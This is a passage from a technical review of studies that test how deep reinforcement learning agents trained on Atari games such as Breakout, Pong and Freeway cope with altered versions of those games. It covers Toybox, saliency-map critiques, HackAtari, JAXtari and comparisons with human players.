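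The planes closely resemble the object-type channels that Vicarious gave A3C, which still averaged only 11.1 points with a raised paddle. Both kinds of input remove colour but keep each object's place on the screen. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders 3 pixels to the right, agents with class masks fell from 802 points to 318, while agents with grey images did not lose points (543 before, 579 after). Masks also did not protect agents when objects behaved differently. In Freeway, crossing is trivial when all the cars are stopped at the edge of the screen, yet agents with binary masks fell from 33 points to 0.

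### Newer methods for visual change

Most of the newest methods were developed on driving, platform and robot-control tasks, so they bear on Breakout only indirectly. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing and control can be separated without redrawing anything. Their method describes each frame by its similarity to a fixed set of reference frames and trains the control layers on those similarities. In a car-racing game, they joined the convolutional layers of an agent trained on red grass to the control layers of one trained on green grass. The combined agent scored 810, while one combined in the same way but without the reference frames scored 157. Control layers can therefore work with convolutional layers from another agent, provided that both agents describe the scene in the same way.

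Zelezetsky and colleagues trained an agent on a simple platform game, then changed the background, added distracting figures or altered the agent's appearance to see how the network's internal activity changed. The output of the convolutional layers moved mostly along directions in which it already varied during training. With new backgrounds, the ten main directions accounted for 87.5 per cent of the shift in the average output. The later layers therefore received familiar kinds of signal, but at unusual strengths. Adding noise along these directions during training raised the score on altered versions by up to 20 per cent. The researchers did not test Atari games, but if the same happens in Breakout, background lines may disrupt A3C by activating features it normally uses for the paddle or ball.

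Agents that learn a model of their environment are also sensitive to changes in the image. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, trained agents on simulated control tasks with clean images and tested them with new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. Two standard model-based methods, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, averaged 599 and 635, about the same as the model-free DrQ-v2 at 626. Park and colleagues point out that a misread image can do extra harm in a model-based agent, because the error grows as the model predicts further ahead. Their own method, which trains the model to make the same predictions from normal and heavily altered images, averaged 778, compared with 752 for the best model-free method.

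Altering images during training is harder when position matters. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a test suite built around a platform game, found that agents failed to learn when training included geometric changes to the image. It suggests they failed because good play depends on where the agent and obstacles are on the screen. Breakout has the same difficulty. Shifting the whole picture up moves the ball and bricks along with the paddle, so the agent still gets no practice with a paddle that is closer to the bricks.

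## Breakout tests that change the ball and bricks

Researchers have to change the game itself, not just the picture, to send the ball along a new path or open a hole in a different part of the wall. In Toybox, a rewritten Breakout that lets them edit a game in progress, trained agents coped with balls launched at almost any angle. But the same agents kept hitting the ball to the same part of the wall, whatever bricks were there. This second result undermines the best-known claim about Breakout agents, that they deliberately dig tunnels.

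### Editing a game in progress

The standard emulator runs the original cartridge's program, whose source code is not available. Researchers can read the screen and the console's 128 bytes of memory, but have no guide to what each byte means. The emulator's designers worked out where the game keeps the score, but to remove a single brick, a researcher would also have to work out how the game stores the wall.

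Tosch and colleagues avoided this problem by writing Toybox, their own versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game much like Pac-Man. Toybox separates each game's configuration, the settings that normally stay the same for a whole game, from its state, which is everything that can change between frames, such as the ball's position. A researcher can pause at any frame, export the state, change it and resume play. The agent then sees an ordinary Breakout screen showing the state the researcher chose.

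Toybox's copy is not exact, so Tosch and colleagues compared how well agents played in it and in the emulator. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms, had each agent play 30 games, and found similar scores and rankings in both. One Breakout agent averaged below 2 points in every trial, although it differed from the others trained with the same algorithm only in its random seed. Vicarious averaged only two A3C agents for each score it reported, so one such failure could have roughly halved a score.

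### Three tests of two agents

In an earlier paper from 2018, John Foley, Tosch and colleagues trained two agents on Toybox Breakout with PPO. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, with a standard deviation of 86. The other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777, with a standard deviation of 154. The agent trained for longer therefore usually cleared the first wall and much of the second.

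The researchers then tested three things they would expect of an agent that had learned to play Breakout. They ran 30 trials for each starting position, because the agents choose their moves partly at random. In each trial the agent had one life, a single wall and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

In the first test, the researchers left only one brick on the board and measured how long the agent took to hit it, repeating this for each of the wall's 108 bricks. The median time ranged from about 20 to about 400 steps, depending on the brick. The longer-trained agent hit more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest times were no better. The researchers had expected similar results on the left and right sides but found no obvious pattern. They concluded that the agents were not particularly good at aiming at a last brick.

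They offered three possible reasons. The agent may rarely have met that brick as the last one, it may have memorised a sequence of moves, or it may have learned only to keep the ball in play. Comparing the agent with a player that returns every ball but never aims would have helped to test the third idea, since such a player also hits the final brick eventually.

The second test launched the ball at 72 angles, spaced 5 degrees apart. Horizontal launches always scored nothing, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls forever. At every other angle, the longer-trained agent cleared all the bricks in at least one of its 30 trials. Tosch and colleagues found both agents remarkably resilient, although scores varied widely and the best of 30 trials is a generous measure. Some of the angles may never have occurred in training.

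The longer-trained agent had more trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept hitting the ball with the exact middle of the paddle, so the ball bounced straight up and down in the centre of the board and the agent made no progress.

This test may be easier than it sounds. If the ball's incoming angle doesn't affect how it leaves the paddle, as in the arcade original, an unusual launch angle matters only until the agent's first return, and the rest of the trial is ordinary play. The result would show that the agents can usually return one unfamiliar ball, though a policy tied to familiar screens should fail to do even that.

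In the third test, the researchers checked whether the agents look for tunnels. For each brick in turn, they removed all the other bricks in its column, so that one accurate shot would open a tunnel to the top. An agent that looks for tunnels should take that shot quickly wherever the column is. The median time to hit the brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending mainly on where the brick was. The longer-trained agent cleared one central column very quickly. It was slower with the column to the left of it and some bricks in the upper left, and slower still with the rest, which all took about the same time. The other agent preferred the right side of the screen.

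Tosch and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that these agents seek out tunnels. Even if some bricks are easier to hit than others, that cannot explain why two agents playing the same game favoured different places.

### How the tunnel claim arose

The claim that DQN had learned to tunnel through one end of the wall goes back to Kumaran and Hassabis in 2015. An agent that looks for the best place to break through would play like this, but so would one that habitually hits the ball to one end. Marcus questioned the claim in 2018, but by then other researchers had begun to look for supporting evidence inside the networks, mostly using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output.

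Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for A3C. They blurred a small patch of the current frame and measured how much the network's output changed:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ gives the scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Suppose the scores for left, right and staying put are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The saliency of that patch is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2) = 1$. Repeating this across the screen produces a saliency map for the policy, and using the value estimate instead produces one for the critic.

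In Breakout, the critic's saliency map highlighted the far left of the brick wall shortly before the agent began a tunnel there, and continued to highlight it for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". But the policy chooses the moves, and its map centred on the ball and paddle. The maps therefore suggest that the critic's value estimate depended on that part of the wall, without showing whether the policy chose moves to send the ball there.

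Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, mapped which pixels mattered to a DQN-style network during six training runs. They traced the network's output back through its layers and divided it among the pixels. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and finally the corners of the playing field, where the agent dug tunnels. The researchers took this as a clear sign of strategic behaviour.

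In the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a stronger kind of test on an image classifier, which they suspected of recognising horses by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the classification, and pasting it into a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse. The equivalent in Breakout would have been to move the tunnel and see whether the agent followed it.

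*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) offers a more modest reading of similar maps. In one of its agents, the highlighted area stayed on the upper part of the wall after the ball had moved away. The paper speculates that the agent has no general concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". This explanation does not quite fit the Toybox agents either. A network cannot distinguish bricks removed by the agent from bricks removed by a researcher, so an agent with this habit should have aimed for the half-open columns, but the Toybox agents mostly did not.

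### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used Toybox to test the tunnel claim directly. They first separated three kinds of intervention according to what each one changes:

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Blurring part of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the board |
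| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player somewhere else |

Saliency maps mostly rely on distorting the game image. A blurred ball never appears in the real game, so we may learn little about how a network plays from its response to one. In research on causation, a "fat-hand" change is one that alters more than the researcher intended.

Whether a change is semantics-preserving or fat-hand depends on the concept being tested. Raising the paddle preserves the concept that the paddle must be under the ball. But it also changes how long the ball takes to arrive, so it is a fat-hand intervention when testing whether an agent understands timing.

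Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C and found a frame with high saliency around a gap in the bricks. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the high saliency should have moved with the gap. They mirrored the bricks alone, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, and the high saliency did not follow the gap in either case. Saliency around the gap weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right.

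The full mirror image is the most convincing of these tests. Moving only the bricks changes the shot the agent needs, so a good player might reasonably look at the board differently. Mirroring everything keeps the ball, paddle and gap in the same positions relative to each other, but the saliency still changed. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended heavily on where the gap was on the screen.

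They measured saliency here rather than where the ball went, and their Amidar experiments show that saliency does not always track changes in behavior. When they altered the displayed score in various ways, the agent played worse to different degrees, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The Breakout saliency maps alone therefore could not rule out that the A2C agent aimed at tunnels. Tosch and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring which bricks the ball hit, though they used different agents.

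Atrey and colleagues also checked how often researchers test what they infer from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. None of the claims about Breakout did. In one of the three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without collecting the pellet.

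### Agents that depend on the bricks

The tunnel claim was originally about DQN, but the Toybox tests used PPO and A2C, which may matter. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and added up the saliency for each type of object. By the end of training on Breakout, bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of the total in DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

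Beylier and colleagues checked this against the agents' play. When the bricks were recoloured, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents scored about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. They also obtained the main saliency results with three other methods.

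This supports the tunnel result for PPO, since an agent whose moves depend little on the bricks should hit the same places whatever the layout. It also means a DQN agent might respond differently to a moved gap. However, an agent's moves can depend on the bricks without the agent aiming at them, and this dependence may only make it easier to disrupt. A simple way to find out would be to repeat the Toybox tunnel test with several DQN agents.

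*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sketches another approach for Breakout, which is to look for a plan inside the network. Researchers would train a simple program to predict from the network's activity which bricks the agent will remove over its next ten hits. They would then track how this information develops during play, and alter the activity to see whether they can make the agent drill at a place they choose. If the agent drilled there, that would be good evidence that the network represents a target and uses it to choose actions.

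Saliency maps are still hard to check on their own. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one experiment, in which they had added the important pixels to the screen themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software to give researchers a system whose workings they fully know. Their version matched a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. Researchers can use it to test explanation methods on the console before trusting them on agents, but it does not show how any particular agent works.

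### Which positions training covered

How well the two explanations of A3C's failure fit these results depends partly on which positions the agents could have reached in training. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a position unreachable if no way of playing the training game could lead to it.

Many of the boards in the tunnel test could not arise in ordinary play. Each board has one column with a single brick left, and the neighbouring columns are intact. If that brick is below the top row, the ball must have removed the bricks above it, but the brick and the neighbouring columns block the way. Only the 18 boards where the remaining brick is in the top row are reachable.

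| Starting position | Can it arise in ordinary play? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual launch angle | Perhaps | Agents mostly coped |
| One brick left on the board | Yes | Quick for some bricks, slow for others |
| Column open except for its top brick | Yes | Quick only in certain places |
| Column open except for a lower brick | No | Quick only in certain places |

Tosch and colleagues reported no general advantage for the top row, where the boards were at least possible, so unfamiliar boards are not the whole reason for the tunnel result.

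The launch-angle result counts against the strong form of the reactivity explanation, in which an agent plays well only on screens much like those it has seen. The result is compatible with a weaker form, because links between the ball's last few positions and a paddle movement could also cover angles between familiar ones. The training-variation explanation fits the result more easily, because the ball's path varies throughout ordinary play and an agent that cannot follow it soon loses the ball and the chance to score more points.

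Neither explanation predicts the tunnel result as well. An agent that reacted to familiar patterns of bricks should have played differently when the pattern was unfamiliar, but these agents kept hitting their usual places. They responded too little to the change, while A3C seems to have responded too much to a raised paddle or a few extra lines on the screen.

The brick pattern also varies throughout training, but agents did not learn to aim at gaps in arbitrary positions, contrary to a simple version of the training-variation explanation. There are two likely reasons. First, the agent's own play determines which patterns it meets, so an agent that prefers the centre will mostly see walls with a hole there and get little practice with holes elsewhere. Second, aiming earns little extra reward because almost any return hits a brick. The longer-trained agent averaged 777 of a possible 864 points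 without flexible aim. Vicarious' test with point-losing bricks had a similar weakness, since brick colour varied in training but an agent could still earn points while ignoring it. For an agent to learn from variation, its reward has to depend on how it responds to that variation.

Researchers can train an agent on more varied situations without changing the game. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the reachable states makes an agent less likely to rely on accidental correlations, and that this should help even in unreachable states. The Amidar experiments in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* support this. A DQN agent that began each training game with 50 random moves collected almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when both were tested from positions human players had reached, and also from altered, unreachable positions.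 In Breakout, researchers could start training games with holes in various parts of the brick wall, then test the agent with a hole in a new place.

Random moves would not help an agent handle a raised paddle, because no sequence of moves in ordinary Breakout changes the paddle's height. For the same reason, an agent's success with new launch angles is a poor predictor of how it would perform with a raised paddle.

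## Modified Atari games played by agents and people

Kansky and colleagues reported no human scores on their altered Breakout games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games and people on 15 of them. People scored higher on 13 of the 15 altered games than on the originals, while most agents lost most of their points. In Breakout, five of the six agents lost more than 90 per cent of their score when the paddle and ball turned red. The paper concludes that such agents consistently rely on shortcuts. It makes a good case for this in Pong but a weaker one in several other games.

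### Editing a game's memory

The altered games come from HackAtari, the researchers' extension of the standard Atari emulator. They didn't have the games' source code and so could not rewrite the rules directly. Instead, HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, for example, one memory cell holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value shows the ball moving toward the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent's paddle stands still until the agent hits the ball. HackAtari offers more than 200 changes of this kind.

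The researchers mostly chose changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. In Freeway, all the cars stop. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so a low score could have come from the added difficulty or from the agent's failure to adapt to the change. If an agent does worse at an easier game, difficulty cannot be the reason.

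HackAtari can recolour objects in Breakout, make the ball drift sideways, or pull it up or down. It has no variant with a raised paddle or mid-screen wall, and the study used only two of the colour changes.

### The players and the measure

The six deep reinforcement learning agents were DQN, three later versions of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. PPO and IMPALA learn a policy and a value estimate together, as A3C does. All six trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames. Other teams had already published most of the trained networks, and C51 was available for only 12 of the games. In the tests, the emulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, so a memorised sequence of moves would soon have failed.

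Each score summarises 30 games over three random seeds. The researchers describe the seeds in one place as three separately trained agents and in another as seeds for the evaluation, so it is unclear how many networks produced each score.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for finding them. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, according to the appendix, but the main text gives both 128 and 134. Each person played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, then 15 minutes on the ordinary version, then 15 minutes on the altered one.

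To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, both measured on the modified game and on the original. A value of −100 per cent means the player has lost its whole lead over random play.

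This measure can give very different results for players with similar scores in the modified game. In ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, people averaged −15.2 and PPO scored 18. Against the motionless opponent, people averaged −12.2 and PPO scored −15. Relative to random play, which scored −20.6 in both versions, people improved by 55 per cent and PPO lost 85 per cent, although they finished less than three points apart. The researchers note that the measure does not compare how well different players play.

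### The scores

People did worse on only two altered games, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The altered Bank Heist added police cars that chase the player but also made robberies worth more. The altered Ms. Pac-Man had a new maze.

IMPALA did best of the deep agents on the altered games, and its average stayed above that of expert human players, but the researchers report that it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The published scores clearly show nine of these losses. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss relative to random play, which reportedly scored 63 in the ordinary game and 90 in the altered one. The 63 looks doubtful, since earlier work cited in the study gives random play only 23 points in ordinary Bowling.

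It is not clear why IMPALA did better than the others. The researchers credit its network in one passage and its training method in another. They also describe PPO's network once as the small one from the DQN paper and once as one in IMPALA's style. If the second description is right, the type of network alone cannot explain why IMPALA did better than PPO.

The Breakout results are in the appendix:

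| | Ordinary Breakout | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| Random play | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With a red paddle and ball, PPO was only three points better than random play. Most agents scored much better when all the bricks were red, the same pattern that Blüml and colleagues found. But i-DQN still lost 60 per cent of its score, so the variety of brick colours in ordinary Breakout did not prepare every agent for the change.

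People averaged 8.4 points on ordinary Breakout (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 14) and 10.3 with the red paddle and ball (4 to 19). This is no evidence of a real improvement, but people's scores clearly did not collapse as PPO's did. People were also far weaker players, and IMPALA still had about seven times as many points as the average person after losing three quarters of its score.

### Shields moved by three pixels

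In Space Invaders, HackAtari moved the player's protective shields slightly to the right, the closest change in the study to a raised paddle. The shields always start in the same place in the ordinary game, and this small shift barely affects the game's difficulty.

| | Ordinary game | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
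| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

With a shift of three pixels, DQN and its two variants lost between 70 and 91 per cent of their lead over random play. PPO lost 19 per cent and IMPALA 29 per cent, but both losses could be due to chance. The A3C agents in Vicarious' Space Invaders test had similarly lost 17 per cent of their lead when the bunkers rose by 3 per cent.

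All five agents had trained with the shields in one place, so the lack of variation cannot by itself explain why only some of them failed. The learning algorithm or the network seems to matter too.

In Bowling, the researchers moved the player's character to the right. None of the six agents lost more than 6 points, and three scored as well as before or slightly better. This suggests that agents can tolerate displacement in general, but it is little evidence about Breakout, because a bowler does not have to meet a moving ball.

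### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The strongest evidence for a shortcut comes from Pong. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the correlation between the two heights is above 99 per cent, so the paddle is almost as good a guide as the ball itself.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) examined SCoBots, agents that receive a list of objects, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and choose a move with a decision tree that people can read. They found that in Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle may be the more dependable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

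To test this, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it keep playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep agents both fell to the level of random play. This is not conclusive for the deep agents, because a missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, and a few green lines had been enough to ruin A3C's play in Breakout. The version with a motionless opponent is a better test because it adds and removes nothing on the screen and makes the opponent easier to beat. DQN's score still fell from 19 to −15, and PPO's from 18 to −15.

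When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs, the agents could play both the ordinary game and the one with the hidden opponent, so they did not need the shortcut to play well. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player.

These agents followed a general rule, keeping level with the other paddle, rather than simply recalling familiar screens. The rule applies at any height, but it tracks the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Training didn't correct this because the two were almost always level. The training-variation explanation therefore fits well, though again not every agent failed. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, and PPO agents that saw the game through OCCAM's object masks fell from 18 to 12, even though the opponent was still visible.

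### From a lower score to a shortcut

In Pong, researchers identified a suspicious cue before changing it. For most of the other games, the 2025 study infers a shortcut from the lower score alone, which could have other causes.

One explanation is that the change removes the agent's source of points. PPO scored 13,525 in ordinary Kangaroo and 0 after the monkeys and coconuts were removed, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. Delfosse and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more than climbing to the joey, which is what the game's designers intended players to do. Agents trained to maximise points therefore learn to stay on that floor and punch monkeys. Without monkeys, that policy earns nothing, however accurately the agent perceives the game.

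Seaquest, in which players command a submarine, shoot enemies and rescue divers, has a similar problem. Removing the enemies cut PPO's score from 1,836 to 0 and IMPALA's from 951 to 0. Without enemies, an agent can score only by rescuing divers. If most of its training reward came from shooting, it may never have learned to complete a rescue, which is a serious limitation but different from mistaking one object for another.

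A second problem is that an agent can fail at an easy game because it adapts badly. The researchers make this point about earlier tests on harder games, saying a low score need not mean the original policy was flawed. Making the game easier rules out difficulty as an explanation, but the agent still faces new situations and cannot learn from them during the test.

Freeway is more convincing because no source of points disappears and a very simple policy is enough: keep walking forward. The researchers stopped the cars in two different arrangements:

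| | Moving cars | Stopped at the screen's edge | Stopped in other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 34 | 40 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |

M-DQN and PPO improved when the cars stopped at the edge but failed in the other arrangement, and IMPALA did the opposite. If these agents had learned that a stationary car is harmless, they should have crossed easily in both. Their moves evidently depended on where the cars stood even when this no longer mattered. However, cars never stop in ordinary Freeway, so the agents had no chance to learn the difference between moving and stationary cars during training. Their policies were narrow, but the result doesn't show whether the algorithm or the uniform training was the cause.

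### Agents that receive objects

The study also tested PPO agents that receive a representation of the objects instead of the ordinary picture. Changes of colour barely affected most of them. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, agents with binary masks scored 256, compared with 259 in the ordinary game. Agents that received each type of object in a separate image scored 390, compared with 371. SCoBots scored only 21 in both versions, far below the other two.

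Changes to the rules still caused large losses in most cases. With the cars in Freeway stopped, agents with object masks or binary masks scored nothing in either arrangement. None of the object-based agents scored in the version of Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts.

SCoBots held up best. They lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games, and in Freeway they improved from 30 to 41 in both arrangements of stopped cars. This is possibly because they receive distances between objects, while a mask marks where each object is on the screen. Mesbah and Wu found a similar advantage for distances in their grid world. But SCoBots also revealed the Pong shortcut, so receiving relations between objects does not ensure that an agent uses the right one.

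These comparisons are somewhat uneven because the agents with binary masks or separate object images trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as long as the ordinary PPO agents. Still, the results show that giving an agent the objects' identities and positions is not enough for it to adapt when the rules change. The Schema Network received object labels too, but it also learned rules for predicting what would happen next and used them to plan.

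### What people bring to the game

Some of the human advantage comes from the study's design. Everyone played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes on the ordinary one, and no comparison group played the ordinary game twice, so practice could account for some of the improvement. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. In Freeway, an instruction page told the human players that all the cars would be stopped, but the agents weren't given this information.

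Practice during the study is unlikely to explain results like Freeway's, where people doubled their score from 17.7 to 35.8. A larger difference between people and the agents is what people had learned before the study. An adult has seen balls and bats of many colours, in many places and under different lighting, so in this sense people had the varied training that the agents lacked.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They built a game with platforms, ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then redrew it in ways that hid what the objects were or how they worked. The layout and rewards stayed the same, and 120 new players tried each version.

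| What the redrawn game concealed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object is | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces support or can be climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| Which things behave alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people explored almost at random, died 40 times on average, and often gave up. Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on redrawn versions of a simpler game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or how they could be used made no significant difference to how long the agent took to learn. But it needed almost twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike.

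Their agent learned each version from scratch, so the experiment was not a zero-shot test and does not show that agents transfer well. But it does show that a game's difficulty depends on what the player already knows. This complicates the use of human scores to decide which Atari changes are simplifications. A change may be easy for people because it matches what they learned elsewhere, yet be new in every relevant respect to an agent that has played only one version of one game.

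The Darmstadt researchers used people in their 2025 study mainly to check that the altered games were no harder, so they would probably reply that they were not comparing how efficiently people and machines learn. Some changes don't need this check. Stopping the cars in Freeway, for example, makes the game easier for any player that simply walks forward, whatever its past experience. The researchers also want agents to have more of the knowledge and biases that people bring to a game, so they could accept that these gave people a head start and say that agents lack them.

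This reply defends the claim that a high score on an Atari game does not imply humanlike understanding, but it does not help to establish why the agents lack that understanding. To find out why, researchers would have to test agents with experience as varied as people's, or people who had grown up with nothing but ordinary Breakout.

### JAXtari

The newest test of this kind is *JAXtari* (2026), in which Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch. Because the rules are written in ordinary code, researchers can change things that HackAtari cannot change through the console's memory, such as the positions of ladders in Kangaroo. The games also run fast enough to train a PPO agent for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

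Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three random seeds, then tested it on modified versions without further training. Scores fell on most modifications, including some that simplified the game or only replaced its graphics. The result extends the 2025 findings to more kinds of change, but it comes from the same research group and covers only one algorithm.

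JAXtari's Breakout modifications change the colours, the ball's speed and path, and the paddle's size. Delfosse and colleagues plot the results for each game but don't list the Breakout scores. They warn that some modifications alter a game's difficulty or its best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. For example, a smaller paddle makes Breakout harder for anyone.

Like HackAtari, JAXtari has no Breakout version with a raised paddle or a mid-screen wall. It has a close equivalent in Pong, a modification that shifts the player's paddle sideways. The Pong paddle normally moves only up and down, so the shift changes the coordinate that stays fixed throughout training, as raising the paddle does in Breakout. Researchers could also use the code to raise the Breakout paddle and test dozens of separately trained agents.

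## Whether training on varied games removes the failure

If A3C failed only because the paddle never changed height in training, an agent trained at many heights should cope with a new one. No published study seems to have trained a model-free agent on Breakout with several paddle heights, or with walls in several places, and then tested it on new ones. The closest evidence comes mostly from other games, and on balance it supports the explanation that A3C failed because its training lacked variation. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a model-free agent trained on 900,000 layouts solved 99 per cent of layouts it had never seen.

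### The versions on the Breakout cartridge

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, came closest to testing this on Breakout itself. The original cartridge holds 24 versions of the game, and a difficulty switch makes the paddle a quarter narrower. Some settings let the player catch the ball or steer it in flight. Others hide the bricks or make the ball go straight through them instead of bouncing back. But the paddle moves along the bottom of the screen in every version.

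The researchers trained separate agents on each version for 200 million steps, using Rainbow-IQN, a model-free descendant of DQN, then tested them on all the other versions without retraining. Agents trained on the ordinary game usually scored lower on another version than agents trained on that version, and the narrower paddle had a statistically significant effect on their scores. But their skill often carried over to some degree, more so in Breakout than in Space Invaders or Freeway.

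In the group of versions called Timed Breakout, agents trained on the ordinary game even beat agents that had trained on the timed game for just as long. The ball moves the same way in both games, but the timed game displays seconds where the ordinary one displays the score. This result casts doubt on the control that Farebrother and colleagues used, because it shows that agents trained on an altered game can score well below what is possible in that game.

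Each of these agents trained on only one version, so the experiment does not show how an agent trained on a mixture would have performed. Rusu and colleagues tried a rough substitute. For each version, they picked the three agents from other versions that played it best, and had one of the three, chosen at random, play each game. The median score was more than 40 per cent of what agents trained on the version itself achieved, and in all three games this method beat using the agent trained on the ordinary game. However, picking the three agents requires trial games on the new version.

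### Practice on the altered game

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained some PPO agents on ordinary Atari games and others on altered ones, for 10 million frames each. The last two columns of the table compare the two groups on the altered game.

| Alteration | Ordinary agents on the ordinary game | Ordinary agents on the altered game | Agents trained on the altered game |
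|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
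| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In seven of the nine cases, agents trained on the altered game did much better on it than the ordinary agents. The same algorithm and network could therefore play these games, and the ordinary agents scored low because of what they had trained on. The clearest example is Pong, where the ordinary agents failed because they relied on the opponent's paddle. Agents trained on the altered game found another way to play and won comfortably.

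In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, by contrast, agents trained on the easier versions also scored nothing, probably because the only points left were at the top of a long climb that they never completed. Lack of practice on the altered version therefore can't explain why the ordinary agents scored zero in these two games. Agents did learn to reach the joey when trained on another version of Kangaroo, which also removes the dangers but starts the player on a randomly chosen floor. Varying the starting point helped them find the reward during training, which is separate from any effect on how they handle new situations.

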